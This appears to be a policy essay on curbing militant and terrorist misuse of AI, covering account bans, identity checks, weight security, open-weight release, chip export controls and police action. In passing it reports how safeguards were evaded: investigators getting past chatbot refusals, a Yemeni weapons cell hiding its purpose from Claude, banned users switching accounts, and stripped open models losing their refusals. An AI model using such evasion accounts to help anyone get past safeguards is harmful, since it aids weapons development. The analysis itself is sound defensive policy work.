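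Four trials are still enough to rule out the possibility that the safeguards stopped nine out of ten such attempts, since the chance of four successes in a row would then be one in 10,000. The test therefore shows that experienced investigators could usually get past the safeguards of the time, though it provides little evidence about whether a frightened amateur could.

All four companies said that their products had since improved. OpenAI reran the requests on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which refused the prompts that had produced the three responses OpenAI considered policy violations. The rerun is a useful check on those prompts, but a real attacker would have tried new ones after being refused.

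### The weapons cell in Yemen

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a cell in northern Yemen that was working on three weapons programmes. The first was a guided rocket that used a flight computer of the kind found in phones and homed in on its target at the end of its flight. The second was a multistage ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres. The third was a family of missiles called R2000, including a version designed to glide at hypersonic speed.

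The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The software was for guidance, navigation and control, which means steering a weapon and keeping it stable. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the cell hid its purpose and got help with others.

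The cell then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the members returned to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic's investigators uncovered the cell while looking for weapons work among Claude's users. The company closed the accounts and alerted governments and other companies. It has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. But the cell had already built an offline toolkit for simulating flights that worked without Claude or commercial engineering software.

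Anthropic does not say who the cell's members were. Press coverage has mostly pointed to the Houthis, who control the area. *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, treats the location as a sign that the movement wants more sophisticated weapons. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used its AI Claude chatbot* calls Houthi involvement likely, and The National places the cell in Houthi-held territory. Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthi political bureau, told the Associated Press it was "unreasonable and illogical" to think the movement would rely on open sources for its weapons.

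The press inference is plausible, since a group would struggle to test-fire rockets in Houthi territory without the movement's consent. But location alone does not show who gave the orders. Anthropic could ban the accounts without settling that question, while a government planning to retaliate would have to address it.

Trevor Ball, a weapons analyst at Armament Research Services, doubts that the Houthis could build a hypersonic missile, because they lack the production and technical capabilities. He thinks they probably want to depend less on Iranian weapons and parts. If so, the modest rocket programme mattered most, and the cell had got far enough with it to launch a rocket.

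### What the ban achieved

The ban took away the cell's programmers at a bad moment, just after a failed test. But the members kept the code and knowledge they had already gained, as well as the rocket hardware, which never depended on Claude.

A simple formula shows why timing matters. If a project takes A months with the company's model and W months without it, and the ban comes after t months of steady progress, then

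delay = (1 − t ÷ A) × (W − A)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group would need 12 months to finish its project with an AI model and 24 months without one. A ban after nine months, when a quarter of the work remains, would delay the project by three months. A ban after one month would delay it by 11 months. If the group could switch to an open-weight model that would let it finish the whole project in 18 months, both delays would be halved, because losing the original model would add 6 months to a full project instead of 12.

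To act earlier, Anthropic would have had to recognise the project while it still looked innocent. The cell adapted free autopilot software that hobbyists also use for model aircraft. A rule against adapting such software would have stopped the cell, but it would also have stopped many students and drone makers. Linking the cell's sessions together would have been more precise, but it requires the company to keep and analyse more of what its customers write.

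The refusals were probably a better early signal. Anthropic could suspend any account that has several weapons-related requests refused until the user explains the work and proves who they are. Suppose this rule suspends 5,000 accounts a month, 50 of which belong to people building weapons. That is 1 percent, and in the earlier comparison of raids and suspensions, a probability of about 0.6 percent was enough to justify suspending an account. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers to detect and block work on weapons and powerful explosives. These should help only if the company also investigates the people whose requests they block.

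### Where banned users go

A banned user may come back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude for the chikungunya research. The operator regained access within days and later redirected biology questions to other companies' models with looser safeguards. Boko Haram's units also responded to refusals by changing accounts or products.

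Groups that lose access to one model have many others to choose from. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Perplexity assisted in every response in one set of tests and Meta AI in 97 percent, while Claude discouraged violence in 76 percent. Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem. While such differences remain, a strict company mostly protects itself, unless its model is much better than the alternatives.

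A ban can also deprive the authorities of a source of intelligence. Anthropic learned of the failed rocket test because the cell came back for help. Had the company banned the cell a month earlier, the cell might have made less progress, but outsiders might have known nothing about the launch. Similarly, when the chikungunya platform returned, Anthropic saw new research materials and concluded that the scientists were doing more than applying for a grant.

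Watching some users instead of banning them can be justified, but only under narrow conditions. Someone must be ready to act on the information, and the company must be able to withhold dangerous help in the meantime. Police who are about to arrest a cell in London may reasonably ask a company to leave the cell's account open for a week. In northern Yemen, no friendly police force was ready to act, so further watching would have meant giving the cell more engineering help. If an attack followed, a company that had kept an account open for months would also have to explain why.

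Banning a dangerous user without telling anyone can be the worst choice. In 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user's account over violent content but did not alert the police, although some employees wanted to. In February 2026 that user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Alerting the police might not have prevented the shooting, but the ban alone gave them nothing to investigate.

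### The cost to ordinary users

Companies ban large numbers of accounts, for spam and fraud as well as violence. Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025. The blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* relays company figures for the second half of 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals, which means about one ban in 850 was overturned.

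More than one ban in 850 may have been wrong, because the company judges its own mistakes and many innocent users never appeal, since opening an account with a competitor is quicker. A wrongful ban can also affect a whole organisation, for example by cutting off a hospital's software team over one employee's questions.

Stricter filters may leave honest researchers relying on a weaker answer without realising it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Anthropic would start notifying people when it rejected or downgraded their requests on national security grounds. These notices also show plotters which requests attract attention, but they may still be worthwhile because visible safeguards can deter people who would otherwise keep trying.

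Defenders also need help with dangerous subjects. While investigating the July break-in, Hugging Face turned to Chinese open-weight models after leading closed models misclassified its analysis as an attempted attack and refused to help. A quick exemption process for known security teams would have reduced the harm.

### Checking who the user is

Banning an account does little if the user can open another for free. Anthropic found one Iranian malware developer using free accounts across 16 organisations registered with Claude. If each new account had required a valid identity document, the developer would have needed 16 identities or access to someone else's account.

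Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* reproduces an Anthropic help page saying that the company is rolling out identity verification for "a few use cases". A company can also offer tiered access, in which anyone may use a basic model but only approved users get detailed help with virology or hacking. This is easier to justify than checking everyone, because most customers are unaffected.

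An identity check can't detect intent, so a lone attacker with a clean record and a valid passport would pass it. But the attacker would have to give a name before asking for help, which raises the perceived chance of punishment and may deter some people. The name also gives police a starting point if the company later contacts them.

Developers can misjudge risk when they rely on signals that are easier to check than identity, such as payment and location. In its reply to GAO, SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, said that it treats paid accounts in the United States as lower risk than free or foreign ones. GAO's investigators were using paid American accounts. A domestic terrorist can easily provide a credit card and an American address, so these alone are poor reasons to relax a safeguard against mass-casualty attacks.

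An identity check verifies the account holder, who may not be the person using the model. Resellers and thieves with stolen access keys can let many unidentified people use one verified account. To close this gap, an AI company would have to require resellers to check their own customers, and cut off resellers that refuse. Identity checks are most likely to harm people with good reasons to hide their names, such as dissidents, and people without accepted documents.

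### Sharing information about threats

When a banned user moves to a competitor, the first company can warn the second. Anthropic says it shared its findings with other companies whose platforms the weapons developers had also used. Technology companies also cooperate through an industry coalition, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, counts the forum among the existing frameworks against terrorist use of these companies' products.

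The forum is best known for sharing digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, which let one platform recognise a file that another has removed. Fingerprints work because copies of a video are nearly identical. Conversations about a bomb differ too much to be matched this way, so AI companies have to exchange less exact evidence, such as payment details, internet addresses and descriptions of a group's methods.

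Sharing also spreads mistakes. In the earlier example of a company searching for plotters, 92.5 percent of the users still under suspicion after staff review were innocent. If that company sent only these users' names to five competitors and they banned them all, each innocent user would lose access to six services and might never learn why. Companies should therefore share the evidence too and let each recipient judge it.

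Governments can act on a warning in ways that companies cannot, including by finding the people behind an account, but their powers over the companies are weaker. GNET found that, of the institutions it reviewed, only the European Union's AI Office had real enforcement power over the companies, including the power to demand access to a model. However, terrorism is not one of the specific risks the office governs. Much of the present cooperation therefore depends on companies volunteering information that may embarrass them.

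### Protecting weights from theft

All of these measures work only if the developer still controls the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without an account that the developer could ban, and can then remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The developer can fix the security hole but cannot disable the thief's copy.

Developers can reduce the risk of theft by keeping few copies of a model's weights, letting few employees handle them and requiring two people to approve any transfer. They can also limit how fast data leaves their servers, because the weights are large files. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, a private model of that size would fill 2.8 terabytes. A thief copying it at 100 megabytes a second would finish in less than eight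 hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte a second, the theft would take more than a month, and security staff would have far longer to notice it. The limit would affect chatbot users much less, because text takes up little space.

Limiting how much data can leave a company's servers doesn't stop an employee from walking out with the model files on a storage drive. The limit also has to be in place before a theft, whereas a company can ban a user after it notices trouble. Few terrorist groups could steal the files themselves, but if a state or criminal gang did so and shared them, groups with no hacking skill would benefit too.

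### Why open release is final

A developer that publishes a model's weights voluntarily gives up control of the model. If it later discovers that the model helps with weapons, it can remove the files from its own website but not the copies that people have already downloaded. A company that finds the same problem in a model it runs on its own servers can restrict the model the same day.

Release also lets users alter the model. Tech Against Terrorism tested 13 models whose safeguards other people had removed, and all 13 failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 97 out of 100 with its safeguards and about 3 without them. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo* reports that copies of new models without safeguards now appear online in under three days on average, down from more than 24 days in 2024. Modified copies of one Alibaba model appeared within a day, and the researchers found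 that a copy running on a laptop would answer requests about explosives and a biological toxin.

In September 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 collections of files advertised as uncensored or without safeguards. This figure does not measure how many could give working advice on weapons. Hadley acknowledges that removing safeguards can make a model perform worse, and a model that is willing to answer may still be wrong. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of extremists using the models without safeguards that it tested, apart from one chatbot that a self-described Nazi was selling. This is only mildly reassuring, because private use would be very hard to detect.

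The largest models need more hardware than most people have at home. Hadley worries that someone will run a stripped version in a permissive country and sell access to it. A government might be able to find the computers and operator behind such a service, unlike a private copy on a laptop.

Open models also have large benefits. Hospitals, companies and governments can run them without sending private data abroad, and researchers can study them directly. Hadley calls them among the most valuable developments in the field, and Tech Against Terrorism (2026) says it is not arguing for a ban. It wants developers to test how easily others can remove a model's safeguards, and to publish the results, before releasing the model. If the safeguards come off easily and the model is highly capable, Hadley thinks the right response may be a controlled release or no release.

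### When waiting is worth the cost

A developer unsure about a model can run it on its own servers for a year before deciding whether to publish the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that open release yields 10 units of benefit a year and access through the developer's servers yields 6. Suppose also that the model has, with probability p, an unnoticed dangerous capability that would do 400 units of harm if the weights were public.

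Over two years, immediate release is worth 20 − 400 × p units. If the developer waits, it gets 6 units in the first year. In the second year it gets 10 if it has found no problem and releases the weights, or 6 if it has found one and keeps them private. Waiting is therefore worth 16 − 4 × p in total, which is more than immediate release if p is above about 1 percent. At 5 percent, waiting is worth 15.8 units and immediate release is worth 0.

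This makes two optimistic assumptions, that a year of supervised use would reveal the danger and that the developer would prevent serious harm during that year. It also assumes that no similar model is already available. If a competitor has published one, releasing another might add only 40 units of harm instead of 400, and waiting would be worthwhile only if p were above about 11 percent. Holding back a model therefore protects the public much more if it is the first with a dangerous capability than if several others already have it.

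For models already public, the remaining option is to make dangerous versions harder to find. Tech Against Terrorism wants hosting sites to test copies stripped of their refusals independently, keep those that fail out of search results, and verify the identity of anyone who downloads them. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face calls some of the organization's recommendations incompatible with open research and argues that a stripped model is not necessarily harmful, since some refusals also block useful work. His objection is strongest against removing every such model. An identity check on the most capable copies would still let security researchers download them. It would mainly inconvenience casual users and people who want to stay anonymous, and it would not stop a group whose contact had already downloaded the file.

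## Cutting off access to computing power

A group needs computing power to run a model it has downloaded, so a government that cannot recall the model may still be able to limit the group's access to compute.

AI chips are easier to control than software because they are physical goods from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and TSMC depends on printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide, because a data centre with 10,000 of them uses as much electricity as a small town. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that countries can probably see much of one another's leading AI projects, because training the best models takes many thousands of chips, but they warn that this could change.

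### How much computing a group needs

Developers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A run of 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) produces a large general-purpose model, and is roughly half of what outside analysts estimate for GPT-4. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the theoretical speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Then

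time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

With 10,000 chips, the run takes 10²⁵ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The table gives the times for other jobs and numbers of chips. It includes 750 chips because the threshold in a US rule of November 2026 is near that number.

| Job | 10,000 chips | 750 chips | 100 chips | 8 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
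| Training a large model (10²⁵ operations) | 29 days | 13 months | 8 years | 99 years |
| Training a smaller model (10²³ operations) | 7 hours | 4 days | 29 days | 1 year |
| Adapting an existing model (10²¹ operations) | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 7 hours | 3.6 days |

A group with 100 chips would need eight years to train the large model, which would be badly out of date by then. But a group that starts from somebody else's model can adapt it in under four days on eight chips, which fit in a single server. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the large run would cost about $21 million and the adaptation about $2,100. Ordinary gaming cards might also be enough. If each ran at a tenth of the assumed speed, eight of them would finish the adaptation in 36 days.

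Running a finished model takes even less computing power. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each word fragment it generates, so one with 50 billion parameters needs 10¹⁷ operations to generate a million fragments. At the assumed speed, one chip does that in about four minutes. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, but even if the job took ten times as long, it would take less than an hour.

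### Export licences and smuggling

An exporter applying for a licence has to tell the government who is buying the chips, how many they want and where they will be sent. Neither the exporter nor the government can see who uses the chips after delivery. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes the usual way around the controls, which is to declare a permitted destination, often in Southeast Asia, and then reship the chips to China. GeoComply sells location checks, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Shell companies make this evasion easier because a newly registered firm is on no blacklist and can hide the real buyer.

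In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to the news story *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that sum would buy 62,500 chips, enough to finish the 10²⁵-operation run in under five days. In an earlier case, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Members of that network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In late 2026 US authorities were also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia, though the investigation does not establish that the company broke the law.

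Court cases only cover the smugglers who were caught, so the total number of smuggled chips is highly uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

The known buyers of smuggled chips are mostly companies and state institutions, which want thousands of chips to train or run large models. None of these cases involved a terrorist group, perhaps because such groups have little use for that many chips, and a contact who has an ordinary business can buy them one server without a smuggling ring.

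Smuggling rings are vulnerable because they need brokers, freight agents and accountants, any of whom may report them. The Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* announced that the Senate had unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, though the bill still needed a House vote. Rewards seem less likely to expose a cell of six people who trust one another.

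### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would record who owns each chip, from the factory through every resale until it is scrapped. It could show that a buyer in Malaysia had received 2,000 chips and could account for only 500. But if a chip's legal owner is a shell company, an investigator would learn very little from an accurate entry. Hendrycks and colleagues classify adding location features to chips as a "tame" technical problem. They classify enforcing export controls and verifying that owners have scrapped old chips as "wicked" problems, which keep changing as people respond to each solution.

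Location checks test whether a chip is where its owner says. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make a chip in Shanghai reply that quickly to a server in Singapore, some 3,800 kilometres away. Dorsey (2026) says in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated this kind of check on H100s.

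The method depends on knowing which chip is replying. If smugglers extract the secret key with which a chip signs its messages, they can use another device in Singapore to send replies in its place. They can also unplug the chip. A missing reply should prompt an inspection, but by then the chip may be in another country. Switching off chips that fail to reply would be a stronger measure, but it would give hackers a way to shut down a hospital's computers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would make American chips less secure even without such a switch.

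The Chip Security Act would make checks like these compulsory for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted several methods, including on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and timed replies to a trusted server. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to put the act into the annual defence bill. The bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. Under the act, the Commerce Department would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

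An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. A few days before Eastland's report, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can locate its processors for government audits. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking may be infeasible, though the software is untested against determined smugglers.

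None of this lets a government identify who is using the chip. If a militant cell rents time on a server in Singapore, or logs in to one with a legitimate customer's stolen password, the location check will correctly report that the server is in Singapore.

### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies saw the advantages of renting computing power well before any militant group had reason to. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips in the early 2020s. Companies in China could not lawfully buy the best chips, but apparently could rent them in neighbouring countries. Blocking these rentals may push some of the companies back towards smuggling.

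A cloud provider can see a customer's payments, logins and computing use, but usually not what the work is for. Encryption may hide this even if the provider inspects the work. Eight chips running at full speed for four days could be training a model on weapons manuals for a cell, or training one to read invoices for a start-up.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. DWT's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024) explains that the providers would also have been responsible for their foreign resellers. The proposal rested on an order Donald Trump signed in January 2021 and a Joe Biden order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement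 AI Executive Order* records that public comments closed on 29 April 2024 and lists no later step. No final rule appears to have been issued by early December 2026.

Such a rule would have made anonymous renting harder, but it concerned foreign customers and was not designed to stop a domestic cell. A shell company could pass the check with genuine registration papers, and a dishonest reseller could vouch for customers who do not exist. A thief using stolen credentials would not face the check, because the account's real owner has already passed it. If a firm spends $1 million a month on cloud services, a thief who adapts a model for $2,100 adds about 0.2 percent to that month's bill, an increase the firm's accountants may never notice.

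### The November 2026 rule

The BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in any country under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure for chips. TechCrunch estimates that this equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

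BIS anticipated some of the obvious evasions. It adds together data centres that share work, so splitting a job between two linked sites does not avoid the threshold. The rule also covers computing that reaches a restricted company through an intermediary, so a data centre has to ask about its customers' customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that if a data centre will not supply this information, BIS presumes the exporter knows of a prohibited use. However, a shell company with a hidden owner can still give false answers.

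The rule was not written with small groups in mind. Eight chips come to about 1 percent of its threshold. The restricted countries include Afghanistan, Iraq, Lebanon and Libya, but not Nigeria, where Boko Haram operates. The rule applies according to where a company has its headquarters, so it does not cover a business that a militant's relative registers in London. The government never enforced an earlier plan to license chip exports worldwide, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that plan would have let companies ship more than twice the current rule's threshold of computing power without a licence, as a low-volume order.

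The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could target a particular group by notifying a company that it needs a licence to send specified items to a named person or destination. If an armed movement were buying servers through a front company, BIS could use such a notice to stop the sale without waiting for a general rule, but an intelligence agency would first have to identify the front company.

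The rule may also be open to challenge. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming it needed new powers. The House passed that bill by 369 votes to 22 in January (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access and punish violations, but it had not become law by mid-November. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises the Senate version for defining cloud services too narrowly. Congress may settle part of the question in the defence bill, which is due to include the AI Overwatch Act and its restrictions on Chinese AI companies' use of chips in overseas data centres.

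### Reporting large runs and suspending customers

The January 2024 proposal would also have required cloud providers to report foreign customers' training runs that could produce a large model useful for cyberattacks. A provider can estimate the size of a run from the number of chips and how long they run. It is harder to tell training from other heavy use, and a customer can divide a run among several providers so that each sees only a part. Dividing a run slows the training, because chips in different places have to exchange large amounts of data and will spend much of their time waiting.

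The European Union's AI Act puts the duty to report on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. A secret project lacks the reason to comply that a company hoping to sell in Europe has. Adapting a model with 10²¹ operations would also take only one ten-thousandth of the threshold. In Malaysia, data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, the trade minister said in November, according to The Vanguard USA. This disclosure might expose a large unexplained cluster, but eight chips would go unnoticed among thousands of legitimate ones.

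If a provider does suspect a customer, it can suspend their account within minutes. A provider that takes a week to review a warning would still interrupt a 29-day run on 10,000 chips with three weeks to go, but an adaptation on eight chips would finish before the review did. The customer may also have downloaded partly trained copies of the model and can continue elsewhere from the latest one. However, a provider that preserves a suspended customer's files may give the police better evidence than an AI company could, including the training data and the adapted model.

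Suspending a cloud account can harm an innocent customer much more than suspending a chatbot account, because the customer may use it to run a shop's website or a clinic's appointment system. In the earlier example, suspending an AI user did 0.5 units of harm if the user was innocent, and was worthwhile when suspicion exceeded about 0.6 percent. If suspending a cloud customer does 20 units of harm and everything else stays the same, the threshold rises to about 17 percent. A provider can avoid most of that harm by cutting off the customer's AI chips while leaving their ordinary servers running.

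Suspending an account does little against a reseller's customer or someone using a stolen password unless the provider can find the person behind the account. Suspending the whole reseller also cuts off its other customers, and a thief whose stolen password is changed can look for another. A cell can get around a suspension by registering a second shell company, much as a banned chatbot user opens a new account.

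### How far chips resemble uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium, whose control allowed states to enforce rules and limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Chips have much in common with fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Both require a long, expensive industrial process that few organisations can carry out, both have valuable civilian uses, and inspectors can count both.

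The quantity of fissile material that a bomb needs depends on physics and changes little. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as its yardstick for a first bomb. The computing that a given AI capability needs, however, falls as developers find better methods. Suppose it falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, training a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²³, and 100 chips could do it in 36 days instead of eight years. To keep the same model out of reach, a government would have to lower a threshold of 750 chips to about nine, which would cover a huge number of ordinary businesses.

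Chips can also be reused, unlike fissile material. A bomb destroys its fissile material, so each new bomb needs more, but chips that train a dangerous model can train another one the next month. Anyone who gets a copy of the first model doesn't need to repeat the computing that went into it. Models can be downloaded and chips can be rented by the hour over the internet, neither of which is possible with enriched uranium. Nuclear inspectors can detect radiation from stolen material, but a stolen chip emits nothing that distinguishes it from the millions in lawful use.

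Chips lose their usefulness faster than plutonium does, which favours controls on them. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while an AI chip may be uncompetitive after five, so a smuggler who wants to keep up with the leading developers has to keep bringing in new chips. This matters less to a group that needs only one adapted model, since an old chip can run it for years.

The comparison between chips and uranium works well for large training projects, which need thousands of chips for weeks. But it is misleading if it suggests that tracking chips could keep a small cell from getting AI, as guarding uranium keeps one from getting a bomb.

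### Which routes the controls can close

Compute controls can stop almost any non-state group from training a leading model from scratch, at least while such training takes thousands of chips. Few groups would try this anyway, because it costs so much. The most likely exception is a criminal gang with tens of millions of dollars, which would be subject to licensing, customer checks and reporting of large training runs.

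If a group obtains stolen weights, the controls may slow it down. A model the size of Kimi K3, which takes up 2.8 terabytes, would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. That many chips are harder to obtain discreetly than a laptop, and a cloud provider that knew of the theft could look for customers who had suddenly rented about that many. However, 35 chips are only about 5 percent of the November rule's threshold.

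The controls do almost nothing against a group that uses a company's chatbot, since the company supplies the computing power. They also cannot stop a group from running or adapting a small open-weight model. Suspending cloud access is more useful against a service that sells access to a model without safeguards. Such a service needs more chips as it gains customers, and its cloud provider can cut off all those customers at once by shutting it down.

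Chip controls may affect militant groups more by slowing the developers whose models they download than directly. If a Chinese company has fewer chips, it may take longer to train and publish its next open model, and anyone who would misuse it has to wait too. The delay could give defenders time to prepare, but it would not last. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 after years of American export controls, and American companies publish open models too.

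## Arrest, sabotage and military force

Once a group has the models and chips it needs, companies can no longer hinder it by withholding them, but a government can still arrest its members, sabotage its equipment or attack its workshops.

### From a warrant to a missile

The table lists these measures roughly in order of how much harm a mistake does.

| Measure | What the authorities need to know | Who normally approves it | What a mistake leaves behind |
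|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | Grounds to suspect a named person of a crime | Police or a judge | Someone to release and perhaps compensate |
| Search or server seizure | Grounds to think that a place or machine holds evidence | A judge | Property to return |
| Covert sabotage | Which equipment the group uses and how to reach it | A minister or head of government, in secret | Broken equipment, possible injuries and a diplomatic dispute |
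| Strike on a site | What the site is for and who is inside | A head of government or military commander | A ruined building and perhaps deaths |
| Strike on a person | The person's identity, role and whereabouts | A head of government or military commander | A death |

More forceful measures should require stronger evidence, but they usually receive less scrutiny. A judge reads the application for a search warrant, and a defence lawyer can challenge it later. Officials who order sabotage or a strike mostly assess their own evidence in secret.

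In Britain, preparing a terrorist act is a crime under the Terrorism Act 2006 and can carry a life sentence, so police don't have to wait for a finished weapon. The hypothetical cell that asked a chatbot for a weapon design could be guilty long before it built anything, if prosecutors could show what the design was for.

Sabotage becomes attractive when police cannot reach a group but spies can reach its suppliers. In September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah members exploded almost simultaneously, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Israeli intelligence had hidden explosives in the devices and sold the pagers to Hezbollah through front companies. The explosions killed more than 30 people, including children, and wounded thousands. A government could similarly tamper with the flight computers that a weapons cell orders, with less danger to bystanders if the parts were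 made to fail rather than explode.

Tampering with an AI model is harder to limit to the intended target. An agency could publish an open-weight model that gives subtly wrong advice about explosives, but students and safety engineers would download it too. Even the effects of well-targeted sabotage may not last. Analysts estimate that Stuxnet, a computer worm that many attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2009, but Iran replaced them within months.

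### Aum Shinrikyo and the delayed raid

Japanese police first disrupted Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme by accident. In autumn 1990, they arrested three of the sect's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the sect was building chemical weapons facilities on the land, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Members thought the arrests meant a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. They resumed the biological work in 1992. The arrests may have delayed the programme by more than a year, although Bleek thinks the restart had more to do with the whims of the leader, Shoko Asahara.

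In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling around one of the sect's buildings. The sect had been spraying anthrax bacteria, apparently a harmless vaccine strain. Police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack two years later.

On 27 June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, near the lodgings of three judges hearing a land case against the sect. Eight people died. Local police initially suspected a resident. But by early August investigators knew that one of the judges was among the casualties and that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin, according to *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a 2025 book by Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the investigation at the National Police Agency. On 16 November the agency's laboratory found traces of sarin in soil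 from beside an Aum site near Mount Fuji.

Nine days later Kakimi's bureau had a plan to search the sect's facilities with 600 investigators. On 15 December senior officials decided that a search was premature, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025). They planned to base the search on two cases of unlawful confinement, but lacked the evidence to arrest anyone for them. The Tokyo police had the people and equipment for a large raid but no Aum case in their own territory. Officials also feared that officers could be killed entering a sarin plant, and needed protective clothing from the Defence Agency.

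The Tokyo police had a case to investigate from 28 February 1995, when Aum members abducted a notary's employee in the city. Officials eventually set the raid for 22 March. By then the sect had plenty of warning. *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway* (Schreiber, 2026) describes a front-page newspaper report on 1 January about the sarin residue and a magazine article on 16 March predicting a major raid. Kakimi's book also reveals that six followers were serving in the Tokyo police.

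On 20 March members punctured bags of sarin on five subway trains. Fourteen people died and more than 6,000 were injured. A staff statement in the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) cites police evidence that the leaders planned the attack to delay a raid they had discovered was coming. The raid went ahead on 22 March. By early September police had arrested 398 followers, but those still free kept attacking. On 5 May they left a cyanide device at Shinjuku station that experts estimated could have killed at least 10,000 people.

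"We were completely behind," Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025). He now thinks the police could have searched before finishing their investigations. He is probably right, since traces of a nerve agent next to the site were grounds for far more suspicion than any of the earlier examples required. But a raid in November might have met a sect with more and better sarin. After the newspaper report in January, Aum disposed of most of its stock and kept only enough of one ingredient for a small, impure batch. In July 1994, when a chemical leak drew police to its gates, it had also apparently scrapped the truck-mounted sprayer it used in Matsumoto, according to the Senate staff. The attackers in Tokyo had to use plastic bags and umbrella tips instead.

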